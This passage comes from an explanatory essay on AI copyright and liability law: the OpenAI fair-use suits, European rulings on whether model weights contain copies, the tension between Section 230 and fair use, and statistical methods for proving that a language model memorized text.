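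OpenAI's main precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision of the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Stein. Google scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search them, and it showed users a few short snippets from each. The plaintiffs pieced together 16% of a book from snippets, but the court still found fair use because nobody could use the scattered pieces as a substitute for the book. OpenAI argues that its case is easier because it tries to prevent its models from showing any copied text and because the plaintiffs' experts recovered far less of any book. It also argues that copying whole books matters less than how much of them the public can read.

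OpenAI also argues that dilution is not a harm under copyright law. In the Google case, the Second Circuit accepted that a snippet might cost an author a sale by giving a searcher the one fact he needed, but it held that this loss generally did not count because authors do not own facts. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to novels that people write with ChatGPT, arguing that they are lawful competition if they don't copy anyone's expression. The company's economist also compared sales of more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books with sales of books outside the training data and found no statistically significant difference.

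OpenAI's defense against the news publishers relies heavily on the difference between facts and expression. It says a model draws on what it has read to answer questions "in the model's own words", and that newspapers cannot stop it from telling users who will lead the New York Philharmonic. Stein has already held that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas.

That argument works better for news than for novels, because reporters don't invent the events they describe. Novelists invent their plots and characters, so even a summary of a novel in new words might take protected expression. In October 2025 Stein allowed the authors to pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels infringe. OpenAI argues that such claims require examining each output separately and need not delay a ruling on training.

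### The authors' and publishers' case

The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the same training process differently. It points out that each adjustment makes the model better at predicting the words an author actually wrote, and concludes that training encodes word choice, sentence structure and word order, which are the substance of a writer's expression. It adds that an OpenAI presentation described the training objective as making the company's models "want to regurgitate" their training text.

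This argument must overcome the rule that nobody owns a style or a type of sentence. A model takes something Hemingway's heirs could own if it learns his dialogue word for word, but not if it only learns to write short, dry dialogue. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), a law professor's brief supporting fair use, dismisses as vague the claims that models "absorb" expressive value.

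The authors have better evidence about purpose. OpenAI hired Tarun Gogineni in 2022 to improve its models' writing. According to the authors, he considered the displacement of writers "acceptable economic disruption". In 2025, while the novelist George R. R. Martin was suing the company, Gogineni posted that his "research mission" was for a GPT model to write the last two books of Martin's series. Both California judges had found no sign that the companies trained their models to replace the plaintiffs' books, and Chhabria wrote that designing a model to do so would favour the plaintiffs on the first factor. An employee's posts may not prove what a company intended, particularly for models it had trained years before. Many of the internal documents the authors rely on for the rest of their evidence about purpose are blacked out in the public version of their motion.

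They also argue that OpenAI lacked a justification for copying their books in particular. In Warhol, the Supreme Court asked whether a user had a reason to take the specific work, beyond finding it helpful. The authors say that OpenAI and Microsoft admit they could have built a capable general model without the novels. OpenAI answers that training requires an enormous amount of text, and Alsup reasoned that using any one book was about as reasonable as using another. Much depends on whether a developer must justify copying each novel or only the collection as a whole. No developer could ever meet the first test, because a model can always do without one book, but under the second, no single author could ever object.

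The authors adopt Chhabria's theory of market dilution, citing research finding that books with substantial AI-generated text have reached the top of Amazon's Kindle charts and that human-written books have sold worse as a result. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the plaintiffs withdrew one of their key studies after the company showed that their lawyers had not disclosed funding it. The theory is also difficult for the authors because Chhabria thought machine-written books were unlikely to take many sales from well-known writers, and the plaintiffs include John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and Martin. The authors also claim lost licence fees, since companies already pay for licences to train on books. OpenAI replies that this is circular, because a copier owes no licence fee for a fair use.

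Piracy is a separate issue. The authors suing OpenAI say that it downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and that under *Bartz* this was infringement whatever it did with the books afterwards. OpenAI argues that downloading and training were one transformative use, as Chhabria held in Meta's case.

The Times and the other news publishers say that they compete with chatbots more directly than novelists do. A reader who wants yesterday's news can open a newspaper or ask ChatGPT. In their reply to the defendants' motions, summarized in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that copying articles to train models and to supply chatbots with information serves the articles' original purpose of delivering news. They too say that the defendants' experts admit the models could have learned to generalize without the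 publishers' work. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quote Microsoft's lead lawyer saying that chatbots are "designed to answer your question" instead of giving people links to look through.

The publishers think this evidence distinguishes them from the plaintiffs in California. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times says those plaintiffs did not show that AI outputs competed with their products. The publishers also insist that OpenAI must prove there was no market harm, because fair use is its defence. OpenAI has offered evidence from its economist, who found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on users' visits to the publishers' sites, and the Times has a record number of subscribers. The publishers dispute his analysis, but OpenAI says they have produced no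 empirical study of their own.

The two sides often cite numbers about different acts. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations, while the publishers count 10.8 million copied articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Both figures could be right, since the first counts outputs and the second counts articles copied for training. Judge Stein had not yet ruled as of November 2, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

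### The US government and the Copyright Office

The federal government, which is not a party, sided with OpenAI on training three days before the motions. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training and outputs are separate uses, and that a court should judge each on its own. It argues that training makes a copy no reader sees, so the copy cannot replace a newspaper article. An output that reconstructs an article may infringe, but the government says this does not affect whether the training was fair.

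The government calls Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed" because it counts competition from works that copy nothing protected. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and says that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. The comparison leaves out what worried Chhabria most, which is that a model can help add thousands of books to the market in a year, far more than Didion could write herself.

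There is also some tension in how the government treats outputs. It sets aside harm from future outputs because it regards training as a separate use. But it counts outputs, including the stories, songs and film scripts people will write with the finished models, among the public benefits of training. The government could answer that the law recognizes the benefits of new works but does not recognize competition from them as a harm. That answer depends on its rejection of dilution, not on separating training from outputs. Sag, who also supports fair use, would have the court judge transformation by what models produce under realistic conditions.

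The government's interest in the case is partly economic and strategic. It argues that compulsory licensing would favour the largest technology companies and established newspapers and put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Stein may consider these arguments but does not have to follow them.

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had taken a different view in May 2025. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, it concluded that training on a large and varied collection of works will often be transformative, but that the degree depends on what the model does and how the company deploys it. It rejected the argument that training is fair simply because people also learn from books. It also accepted market dilution as a possible harm, though it acknowledged that this was new ground. In its brief, the government says the report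 deserves no deference and notes that the head of the office is contesting her removal from the post.

### Is the model itself a copy?

None of the American rulings decides whether a model's weights can be a copy of a book. Alsup assumed they were copies but did not need to decide the question. In 2023 Chhabria dismissed a claim that Meta's model was itself an unauthorized adaptation of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books, calling the theory "nonsensical", but that claim concerned the model as a whole, not particular passages it might have memorized. The Copyright Office thought there was a strong argument that copying the weights could infringe where a model had memorized protected works.

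The answer matters most when a company publishes its weights. The government's claim that training reveals nothing to the public is easiest to accept when the weights stay on the company's servers. If an open-weight model has memorized a chapter and its weights count as a copy, everyone who downloads the model receives a copy of that chapter. A US court would still have to decide whether that copying was fair use.

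Two European courts took up the issue in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. In response to simple requests, ChatGPT had written out lyrics largely the same as the originals. The parties agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the Munich Regional Court thought they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models contained the lyrics.

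OpenAI argued that its models store no specific texts and reflect only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court held that this made no legal difference. European law gives authors control over reproduction in any form, so it was enough that someone could reproduce the lyrics with technical help, even if the model held them only as numbers spread across its weights. Germany has an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that this covers copies made to analyse texts, but that a model which keeps the lyrics goes beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the infringing outputs, because the prompts were so simple. The judgment was not final, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

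A week earlier, in London, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photograph agency Getty Images had sued over the training but dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Getty argued that the model qualified because making it had involved copying photographs, even if the model did not contain any.

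The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy or had contained one at some time. She held that Stable Diffusion's weights never had, and that they contained only what the model had learned from the images. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to take this point to the Court of Appeal.

The rulings differ in their facts as well as in the laws they applied. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion had stored its photographs, so the judge had no memorized image to consider. The Munich court considered nine sets of lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce on request. A British judge could therefore follow the London decision and still find a copy in a model that reproduced a song, while the Munich decision would allow a German judge to find no copy in a model that retained only general patterns.

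## Do the two claims contradict each other, and would a court care?

Suppose OpenAI wins its New York case because Judge Stein accepts that ChatGPT composes new text. The lender from the taxi example then sues OpenAI for libel, and OpenAI pleads Section 230. The lender's lawyer will ask how OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's text is someone else's information after arguing in New York that ChatGPT composes it.

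This is hard to answer because, under the wording of Section 230, a company loses immunity if it helped create the information, while a company arguing fair use usually stresses how much its software adds to what it copied. Stronger evidence of novelty therefore seems to weaken its claim to immunity. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, call this "somewhat of a Catch-22" for designers. A system that relies closely on particular documents has a better claim to immunity but a worse claim to fair use, and the reverse is true of a system that relies less on any one document.

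### Different acts, laws and outputs

A company can reply that the two defences concern different acts, because it needs fair use for the copying it did during training and Section 230 for text the finished model generates later. The Justice Department likewise wants courts to judge training and outputs separately. But OpenAI defends its training by saying the purpose was to make a model that generates new text, which is a claim about outputs.

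Whether the two claims conflict depends on why a company copied the works. Google scanned whole books to build a search tool that displayed sentences from them, so it could have called those sentences someone else's information without weakening its defence of the scanning. A chatbot company that called its output someone else's information would give up the argument that both California judges accepted.

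The two laws also have different tests. "Transformative" doesn't mean "created by the defendant", so a company can claim the first without admitting the second. It will be harder for the company to describe the facts differently in each case, because both judges will hear testimony about how the same model turns a prompt into sentences. An engineer who testifies in New York that the model composes every answer will struggle to say in the libel case that the accusation came from a blog post.

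Perhaps the two defences apply to different outputs, and the company could claim immunity only for passages its chatbot recites. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley describe a range from search engines to creative engines and place most output of generative models towards the creative end. They think a system that only quotes would have a good chance of immunity, and a legal expert quoted in Fortune agrees that immunity often still applies to such uses. This position is consistent, but it usually leaves the company with only one defence for each output. If the chatbot recites a libellous blog post, the company can tell the lender that the blogger wrote it, but the blogger can then use that admission to sue for copying.

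### Information and expression

The most promising reply is that Section 230 covers information, whereas copyright protects expression. A sentence can convey another person's information in new words, or use that person's words to assert something they never said. The table sorts outputs by whether the information and the wording come from someone else.

| | Someone else's expression | New expression |
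|---|---|---|
| Someone else's information | Example: a search snippet. Section 230 is strong. Copyright requires fair use, which is likelier if the copy serves a new purpose. | Example: a paraphrase of a false news report. Section 230 is arguable. There is no infringement if only facts and ideas carry over. |
| New information | Example: a quotation that the software presents with its meaning reversed. Section 230 is weak. Copyright still requires fair use. | Example: an invented accusation in new words. Section 230 is weak. The copyright position is strong. |

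The two claims are easiest to reconcile when the chatbot paraphrases. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that the lender forged loan papers, and a chatbot repeats the report in new sentences. The newspaper made the accusation, which was already libellous before the chatbot reworded it. The chatbot's company can compare itself to a website operator who corrects a user's spelling.

OpenAI can also argue that it took the newspaper's information but not its expression. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026), news articles that mainly convey facts have "thin" protection, which covers only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying. OpenAI can therefore consistently argue that its models reword the news and say that the news came from someone else.

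Both halves of this position are open to challenge. Another judge could treat a paraphrase as the company's own creation, as Judge Seeborg treated the new advertising language in *Bouck*. Volokh argues on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that when a program makes an accusation in its own voice, readers associate the accusation with the program's credibility, so it may do more damage than a stranger's post.

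The copyright half is weaker for novels. Haviv and colleagues say novels have "thick" protection, so even significant rewording may infringe if it reproduces distinctive characters, relationships or narrative structure.

Both claims can be compatible with exact copying if the copying serves a new purpose. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the standard example, Google's snippets reproduced the books' own words to help searchers judge whether a book was relevant, and the Second Circuit held that this purpose was transformative. If a snippet had contained a libel, Google could have named the book's author as its source without weakening its fair use defence.

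In April 2026 the Third Circuit applied similar reasoning to whole documents. ASTM, a non-profit, writes technical standards and earns about 70% of its revenue by selling them. The startup UpCodes posted the full text of ten of its steel and aluminium standards online for free, because Philadelphia and other places had adopted a building code that requires builders to follow them. Restrepo (2026), in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, held that this use was probably fair, and that a copy can be transformative in purpose even if the text is unchanged. UpCodes posted the standards to show what the law requires, whereas ASTM publishes them as current best practice. For nine of the ten, UpCodes displayed an older version that ASTM had since replaced, because the code required that version.

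In that ruling, the court decided only whether to order UpCodes to take the standards down before trial, and it found the evidence of market harm inconclusive. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the decision contradicts the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thinks the ruling could help AI companies win but doubts that it will be easy to apply to them.

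However, UpCodes had an unusually good reason to copy, since it could not publish the law without the standards' text. A chatbot that recites a recent news article to someone who wants the news has no such reason. Its use looks more like that of the Internet Archive, which lent out free digital copies of books. As Restrepo noted, the Archive lost because the copies served the books' original purpose of being read. The chatbot company might be immune from a libel claim by a person the article defamed, but it would have a weak defence against a copyright claim by the newspaper.

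A company that copies words but changes their meaning can end up unable to rely on either claim. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley describe a 2021 Google search about what to do when someone has a seizure. The software took text from a website's list of things not to do and displayed it as advice. Every word came from the website, but the software had created the dangerous instruction, so they think courts would be less inclined to grant immunity. If the website's owner sued for copying, Google would also need a fair use defence, which might cover a few lines. A longer extract that misled readers would be difficult to defend under either law.

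A company can make both claims about a paraphrase without contradicting itself. If the model invents an accusation and puts it in new words, however, the company can take only its copyright position. Chatbot libel plaintiffs usually say the software made the accusations up, as Walters and Starbuck both did, so that consistency will seldom help a company in the libel suits it faces.

The two claims don't conflict if the company says that the user, rather than an author in the training data, provided the information, because a text can be new and still be the user's. The company can make the same argument in a copyright case. Haviv and colleagues cite *Cablevision*, in which the court held that subscribers who chose programmes on a cable company's recording service made the copies. The courts in *Bouck* and the Munich lyrics case did not accept such arguments.

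### Is the output the company's own speech?

Some companies make a third claim, that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The main test so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's teenage son killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss her suit, citing earlier cases in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. The company's lawyer argued that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News.

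Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on May 21, 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" at that stage. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) reports that she did allow the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argued that the ruling broke with a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. The parties settled in January 2026, before the court gave a final answer on whether the output is speech.

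The speech defence is compatible with fair use, since a company can describe its outputs as new expression under both. It conflicts with Section 230 if the company says it is the speaker. A company can avoid the conflict by relying on users' right to receive speech, which doesn't depend on who is speaking. Character Technologies relied partly on that right.

TikTok has already lost immunity because of a similar conflict. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of it on her personal feed, and her mother sued. Weeks before the Third Circuit ruled, the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's curated feed is its own expressive product, which the First Amendment protects. Shwartz (2024), in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, reasoned that the feed must then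 also be TikTok's own speech under Section 230, rather than information from someone else. TikTok had conceded that the complaint described an algorithm like those in *Moody*. Shwartz also quoted Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that platforms claim to be "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when it could make them liable.

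The court's step from the First Amendment to Section 230 is open to challenge. A newspaper that selects readers' letters exercises its own First Amendment judgement, but the readers still wrote the letters, and Section 230 protects online services that make such selections. Shwartz acknowledged that the ruling might depart from those of other appeals courts. *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024) is critical of the ruling. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) supports the result but disputes the court's reasoning.

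This objection helps TikTok more than it would help a chatbot company. TikTok selected a video that someone else made, whereas a chatbot company that claimed its output as its own speech would be claiming the words themselves. The Third Circuit left open whether TikTok would have been immune if Nylah had searched for the video, because TikTok might then look like a "repository of third-party content". A chatbot company could point out that its software also responds to what users type, but a chatbot may answer with a sentence that nobody else wrote, while a search leads to a video that someone else posted.

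### The claimants' version of the problem

People who sue AI companies have the opposite problem. Novelists and newspapers say that models copy their work, while libel plaintiffs and bereaved families say that a chatbot's words are the company's own. If every output were a copy of someone's writing, companies would have a much better claim to Section 230 immunity. But one claimant's argument doesn't bind another, so the novelists' arguments cannot defeat the Raine family's case.

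A single claimant may make both arguments. The Times alleges in its complaint that the chatbots recite its articles and that they invent others and attribute them to the paper. These allegations are consistent because they concern different outputs.

Claimants can combine the two claims more easily than companies can, because a company loses the immunity if it is even partly responsible for the content. The lender can accept that an accusation began in a blog post and still argue that the chatbot made it worse, for instance by adding an invented bank fraud conviction. But proof that an answer matches the blog post almost word for word helps the blogger's copyright case and hurts the lender's libel case.

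### What a court could do about it

A company may plead both claims in one federal lawsuit. Rule 8(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, lets a party state as many defences as it has, "regardless of consistency". Parties have to file their defences before they know what the evidence will show.

Meta used this freedom in *Bouck*. It first called the advertisements the scammers' information, and later won dismissal on the plaintiffs' theory that the false statements were Meta's own.

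Judicial estoppel limits how far a party can change its position after winning. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001). In the 1970s the two states ended a dispute over lobster fishing by agreeing that "Middle of the River" in a 1740 royal decree meant the middle of the main shipping channel. In 2000 New Hampshire sued for the whole river, including a naval shipyard, arguing that the boundary ran along Maine's shore. The Court held that judicial estoppel barred the claim.

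A court deciding whether to apply judicial estoppel usually asks whether the new position is clearly inconsistent with the old one, whether the party persuaded a court to accept the old one, and whether the change would give the party an unfair advantage or unfairly harm its opponent. Judges have discretion and need not treat these as rigid requirements. But if no court accepted the earlier position, there is little risk of contradictory rulings. In 2014, the Fifth Circuit upheld an estoppel against a shipping company that had persuaded a court that its leases of certain boats were valid and then asked the same court to declare them void.

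Under these conditions, AI companies face little risk so far. OpenAI had won neither argument as of early November 2026. Meta had won on fair use in *Kadrey* before Seeborg ruled on its Section 230 defence in *Bouck*, but its two positions are not clearly inconsistent. The first concerned why Meta trained its models, and the second concerned who had supplied the message of particular advertisements.

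Plaintiffs can use a company's earlier statements without proving estoppel, because the rules of evidence generally let one side quote the other's statements against it. The company can then explain them. A lawyer's legal argument from another case is weak evidence, but a factual account of how a model works may be more useful. The lender could cite OpenAI's statement that its model stores no particular excerpt and ask how the blogger's accusation got into the answer. OpenAI could reply that a model can learn a widely repeated claim without storing any one article. That explanation would be plausible for a rumour on hundreds of websites, but much less so for a single obscure post.

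Estoppel would hurt a company only if it had won one case by persuading the court that its model never repeats its sources, and could prove in a later case that someone else had made the accusation at issue. Without that proof, its Section 230 defense would fail anyway. The more likely harm is delay, because a plaintiff who can quote the company's own account of how its model composes new text gives the judge a reason to let the case continue.

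## How can one tell that a passage was memorized and not merely predicted?

The blogger's copyright claim and the company's Section 230 defence can both depend on showing that the chatbot's words came from the blog post. Words that appear in both the chatbot's answer and the post prove little by themselves, because a good language model can write the same words as an existing text without having memorized it.

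A short match may be a coincidence or a common phrase. Most people would finish "at the end of the" with "day", and so would a model. A match can also occur because the user supplied the words in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They asked it to repeat the first fifty tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from that data, and it did so exactly 70.1% of the time. It also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after training ended. Without the second test, a researcher could have concluded that the model had memorized most of the first sample.

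The same mistake is possible with more serious methods. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed an automated search for a prompt that makes a model write a chosen sentence, counting the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take," passes this test. Using a slightly relaxed version, Cooper and colleagues found that a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals also passes, although the model, Llama 2 13B, had finished training long before. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method cannot prove it.

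### Length and probability

To guard against such errors, researchers usually count a passage as memorized only if the model reproduces at least fifty tokens of it (about 37 words), exactly or nearly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes this minimum as the field's standard.

Length matters because of the way probabilities combine. The probability that a model writes a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated after the tokens before it:

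P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a passage is so conventional that the model gives each correct token a 90% probability. The model will write ten such tokens in a row about 35% of the time, but fifty in a row only about 0.5% of the time. It is likely to reproduce a fifty-token passage exactly only if it gives every token a probability close to 100%, as with the famous speech in the earlier example. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can calculate the chance of an exact copy without having the model write one, by feeding it the passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each actual next token.

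The fifty-token threshold is only a rule of thumb. A model will count from 1 to 100, or repeat "I love you", for much longer than fifty tokens, whether or not it has seen that exact text. Carlini and colleagues found such false positives in 2021, in the first study to extract training data from a large language model. Cooper and colleagues found informally that Llama 3.1 70B will also keep repeating "green pizza telescope", a phrase that presumably nobody had written before. The rule can also miss memorized text that is shorter than fifty tokens, such as a ten-word sentence. Copyright law has no such minimum, and "E.T. Phone Home!!" was long enough to infringe.

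### The matched comparison

Instead of relying on length alone, Cooper and colleagues measure how well the same model predicts similar text that it cannot have memorized. Suppose a newspaper wants to show that a model memorized a fifty-token passage from its investigation of the taxi trade. It would proceed as follows:

1. It fixes the procedure in advance, including the model, the prompt and the score. The prompt might be the fifty tokens that come before the passage in the article, and the score might be the probability that the model continues with the passage exactly.
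2. It collects control passages, which should resemble the candidate passage in source, format and length. The newspaper could take them from its own investigations that appeared after the model's training ended.
3. It chooses a false-positive rate, which is how often it will accept a wrong claim of memorization about a passage that the model never saw.
4. It scores all the controls and uses the highest scores to set a threshold that matches this rate.
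5. It scores the taxi passage in the same way and claims memorization only if the score is above the threshold.

The researchers express the result as a conformal p-value, where N is the number of controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If the newspaper has 999 controls and four of them score at least as high as the taxi passage, p is (1 + 4) / (999 + 1), or 0.005. The newspaper could then claim that the model memorized the passage if it had chosen a false-positive rate of 1%, but not if it had chosen 0.1%.

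The formula works because, if the model had never seen the taxi passage, the passage would be just like the controls and equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 scores. Its chance of ranking in the top five would then be five in a thousand. With 999 controls, p can never fall below 0.001, so a newspaper that wants stronger evidence needs more controls.

A p-value of 0.005 means that a passage the model had never seen would score this well about once in 200 attempts, not that there is a 0.5% chance that the newspaper is wrong. So a newspaper that tested 5,000 passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1% could expect about five false claims even if the model had seen none of them. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with the simplest statistical correction, holding the chance of even one false claim to 0.1% across 5,000 candidates would take about five million controls. A judge therefore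 has good reason to ask how many passages a party tested before it chose the ones to show in court.

The test can support a claim of memorization, but a low score cannot refute one, so it does not help the company much. The model may have memorized the passage and still fail to produce it from that particular prompt.

### Testing OLMo on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all of which were in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model fifty tokens of each passage, had it write the most probable continuation, and checked whether the next ten or fifty tokens matched the original exactly.

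| Length of the match | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the rate at which the same test flags text that the model cannot have memorized. At ten tokens it equals 24% of the apparent successes, so an experiment without controls would have overstated memorization. The comparison does not show which of the ten-token matches are false. At fifty tokens the floor nearly disappears. Even the remaining 0.04% is too high, because it comes from a single control (plus the one the formula always adds), and that control turned out to contain text written before training ended.

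The researchers then used the probability of each continuation as its score and allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Many ten-token continuations are almost certain even if the model never saw them in training, so a ten-token match had to have a probability above 95% to count. A fifty-token continuation needed only about nine in a million, because the model gave almost no unseen continuation of that length a higher probability. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers found evidence of memorization for 1.06% of the ten-token continuations and 2.64% of the fifty-token ones. Long passages therefore provide better evidence of memorization, although the model reproduces short ones more often.

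All of these results depend on the controls. Twelve of the 5,000 control entries from 2024 contained older text that the model had probably seen, which set the threshold for detecting memorization too high. Removing them raised the measured rate of memorization at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Badly matched controls can cause the opposite error. If the newspaper's candidate were a stock market report, which uses the same formulas every day, and its controls were opinion columns, the threshold would be too low, and the newspaper might mistake a routine sentence for a memorized one. Sometimes no good match exists. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a researcher who wants to test an existing one has to compare it with other mysteries or with English prose in general, and should qualify any claim that it was memorized.

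### Can a model complete text it never saw?

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a 2025 paper by Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, argues that a successful completion is weak evidence of memorization. If that is right, a company could answer the blogger by pointing out that its model sometimes writes existing sentences that were never in its training data.

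Cooper and colleagues reply that the 2025 paper did not remove near-duplicates of training text from the passages it treated as unseen. If a paragraph appears in the training data with different punctuation or one changed word, a search for the exact paragraph would not find it, but the model would still have learned it. They therefore treat a passage as unseen only if the training data contain neither the passage nor a version of it with only a few changes.

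They also argue that the objection goes too far. If a model often completes text it never saw, the controls in a matched comparison will also score well, which raises the threshold for claiming memorization to a score that unseen text rarely reaches.

This answers the general objection, but it is difficult to apply to commercial models. Someone has to decide how many changes a near-duplicate may contain, and outsiders usually cannot search a company's training data for one. The difficulty matters less for a copyright claim, because a model that learned the blogger's paragraph from a copy with a misplaced comma still learned that paragraph.

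### Memorized text that nobody could extract

Cooper and colleagues also examined how much of a single book a model had memorized. Because a book is not a random sample, they could not calculate a false-positive rate. They instead compared four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model made by Meta, with newer books by the same authors. For example, they compared Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which appeared after training ended. They removed passages that the newer book quotes from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest remaining fifty-token score, rounded up, as the threshold.

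The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, and any passage from the older book that scored higher counted as memorized. One of the four older books, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, had almost no such passages, so a model does not necessarily memorize a book that is in its training data.

A passage can pass this test even though the model would never write it in practice. If a model writes a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it writes the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it meets two conditions:

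1. Its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison.
2. Someone using a fixed procedure can get the model to produce it, with near certainty, within a realistic number of attempts.

As an illustration, they allow 100,000 attempts and require a 95% chance of success, which means each attempt must have at least a one in 33,000 chance of succeeding. Procedures other than random sampling also qualify. One algorithm they used takes about as much computation as twenty attempts, and it recovered some passages that random sampling would not have reached in 100,000.

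A passage that a user can extract within 100,000 attempts is more than ten quadrillion times as probable as the highest-scoring passage in any of the cleaned control books. This difference is also an answer to an argument related to Tyler Cowen's toothpick joke, that a language model is like a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually type all of Shakespeare. Any text is possible given enough attempts, but the number needed varies enormously.

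Of the two conditions, a claim about an infringing answer needs the second, because nobody receives a passage that the model never writes. The first bears on whether the weights contain a copy, but a passage that barely meets it would be a weak example. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over fifty tokens works out to about 38% per token. The model has learned something about that passage, since unseen prose by the same author gets lower probabilities, but this is very different from ChatGPT writing out song lyrics on request, as it did in the Munich case. Statistics cannot settle how much of a text the weights must hold to count legally as a copy.

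### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that modified versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. That percentage was based on short matches, but the models also reproduced single passages of more than 460 words word for word.

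The percentage and the long passages come from different measurements. To calculate the percentage, the researchers split each of 81 books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. They had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt in about half as many words, then had the modified models write the excerpt from its summary 100 times. Software then found every run of five or more words that an output shared with any part of the book, excluding runs that also appeared in the prompt. The percentage is the share of the book's words that fell within at least one of these runs.

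In September, Cooper, who led the work on matched comparisons and wrote the earlier essay with Grimmelmann, published a critique of the paper. People considering copyright lawsuits had been asking whether they could cite the paper as evidence. Cooper objected that five-word matches are too short to distinguish memorization from coincidence. A model asked to describe a kitchen might write "two cups on the table" whether or not it had memorized a novel containing that phrase. The procedure generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, which gave the models many opportunities for such coincidences, and it counted a single match as covering every place where the phrase occurs in the book. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Liu and colleagues reported coverage of 20–51% although no output had matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

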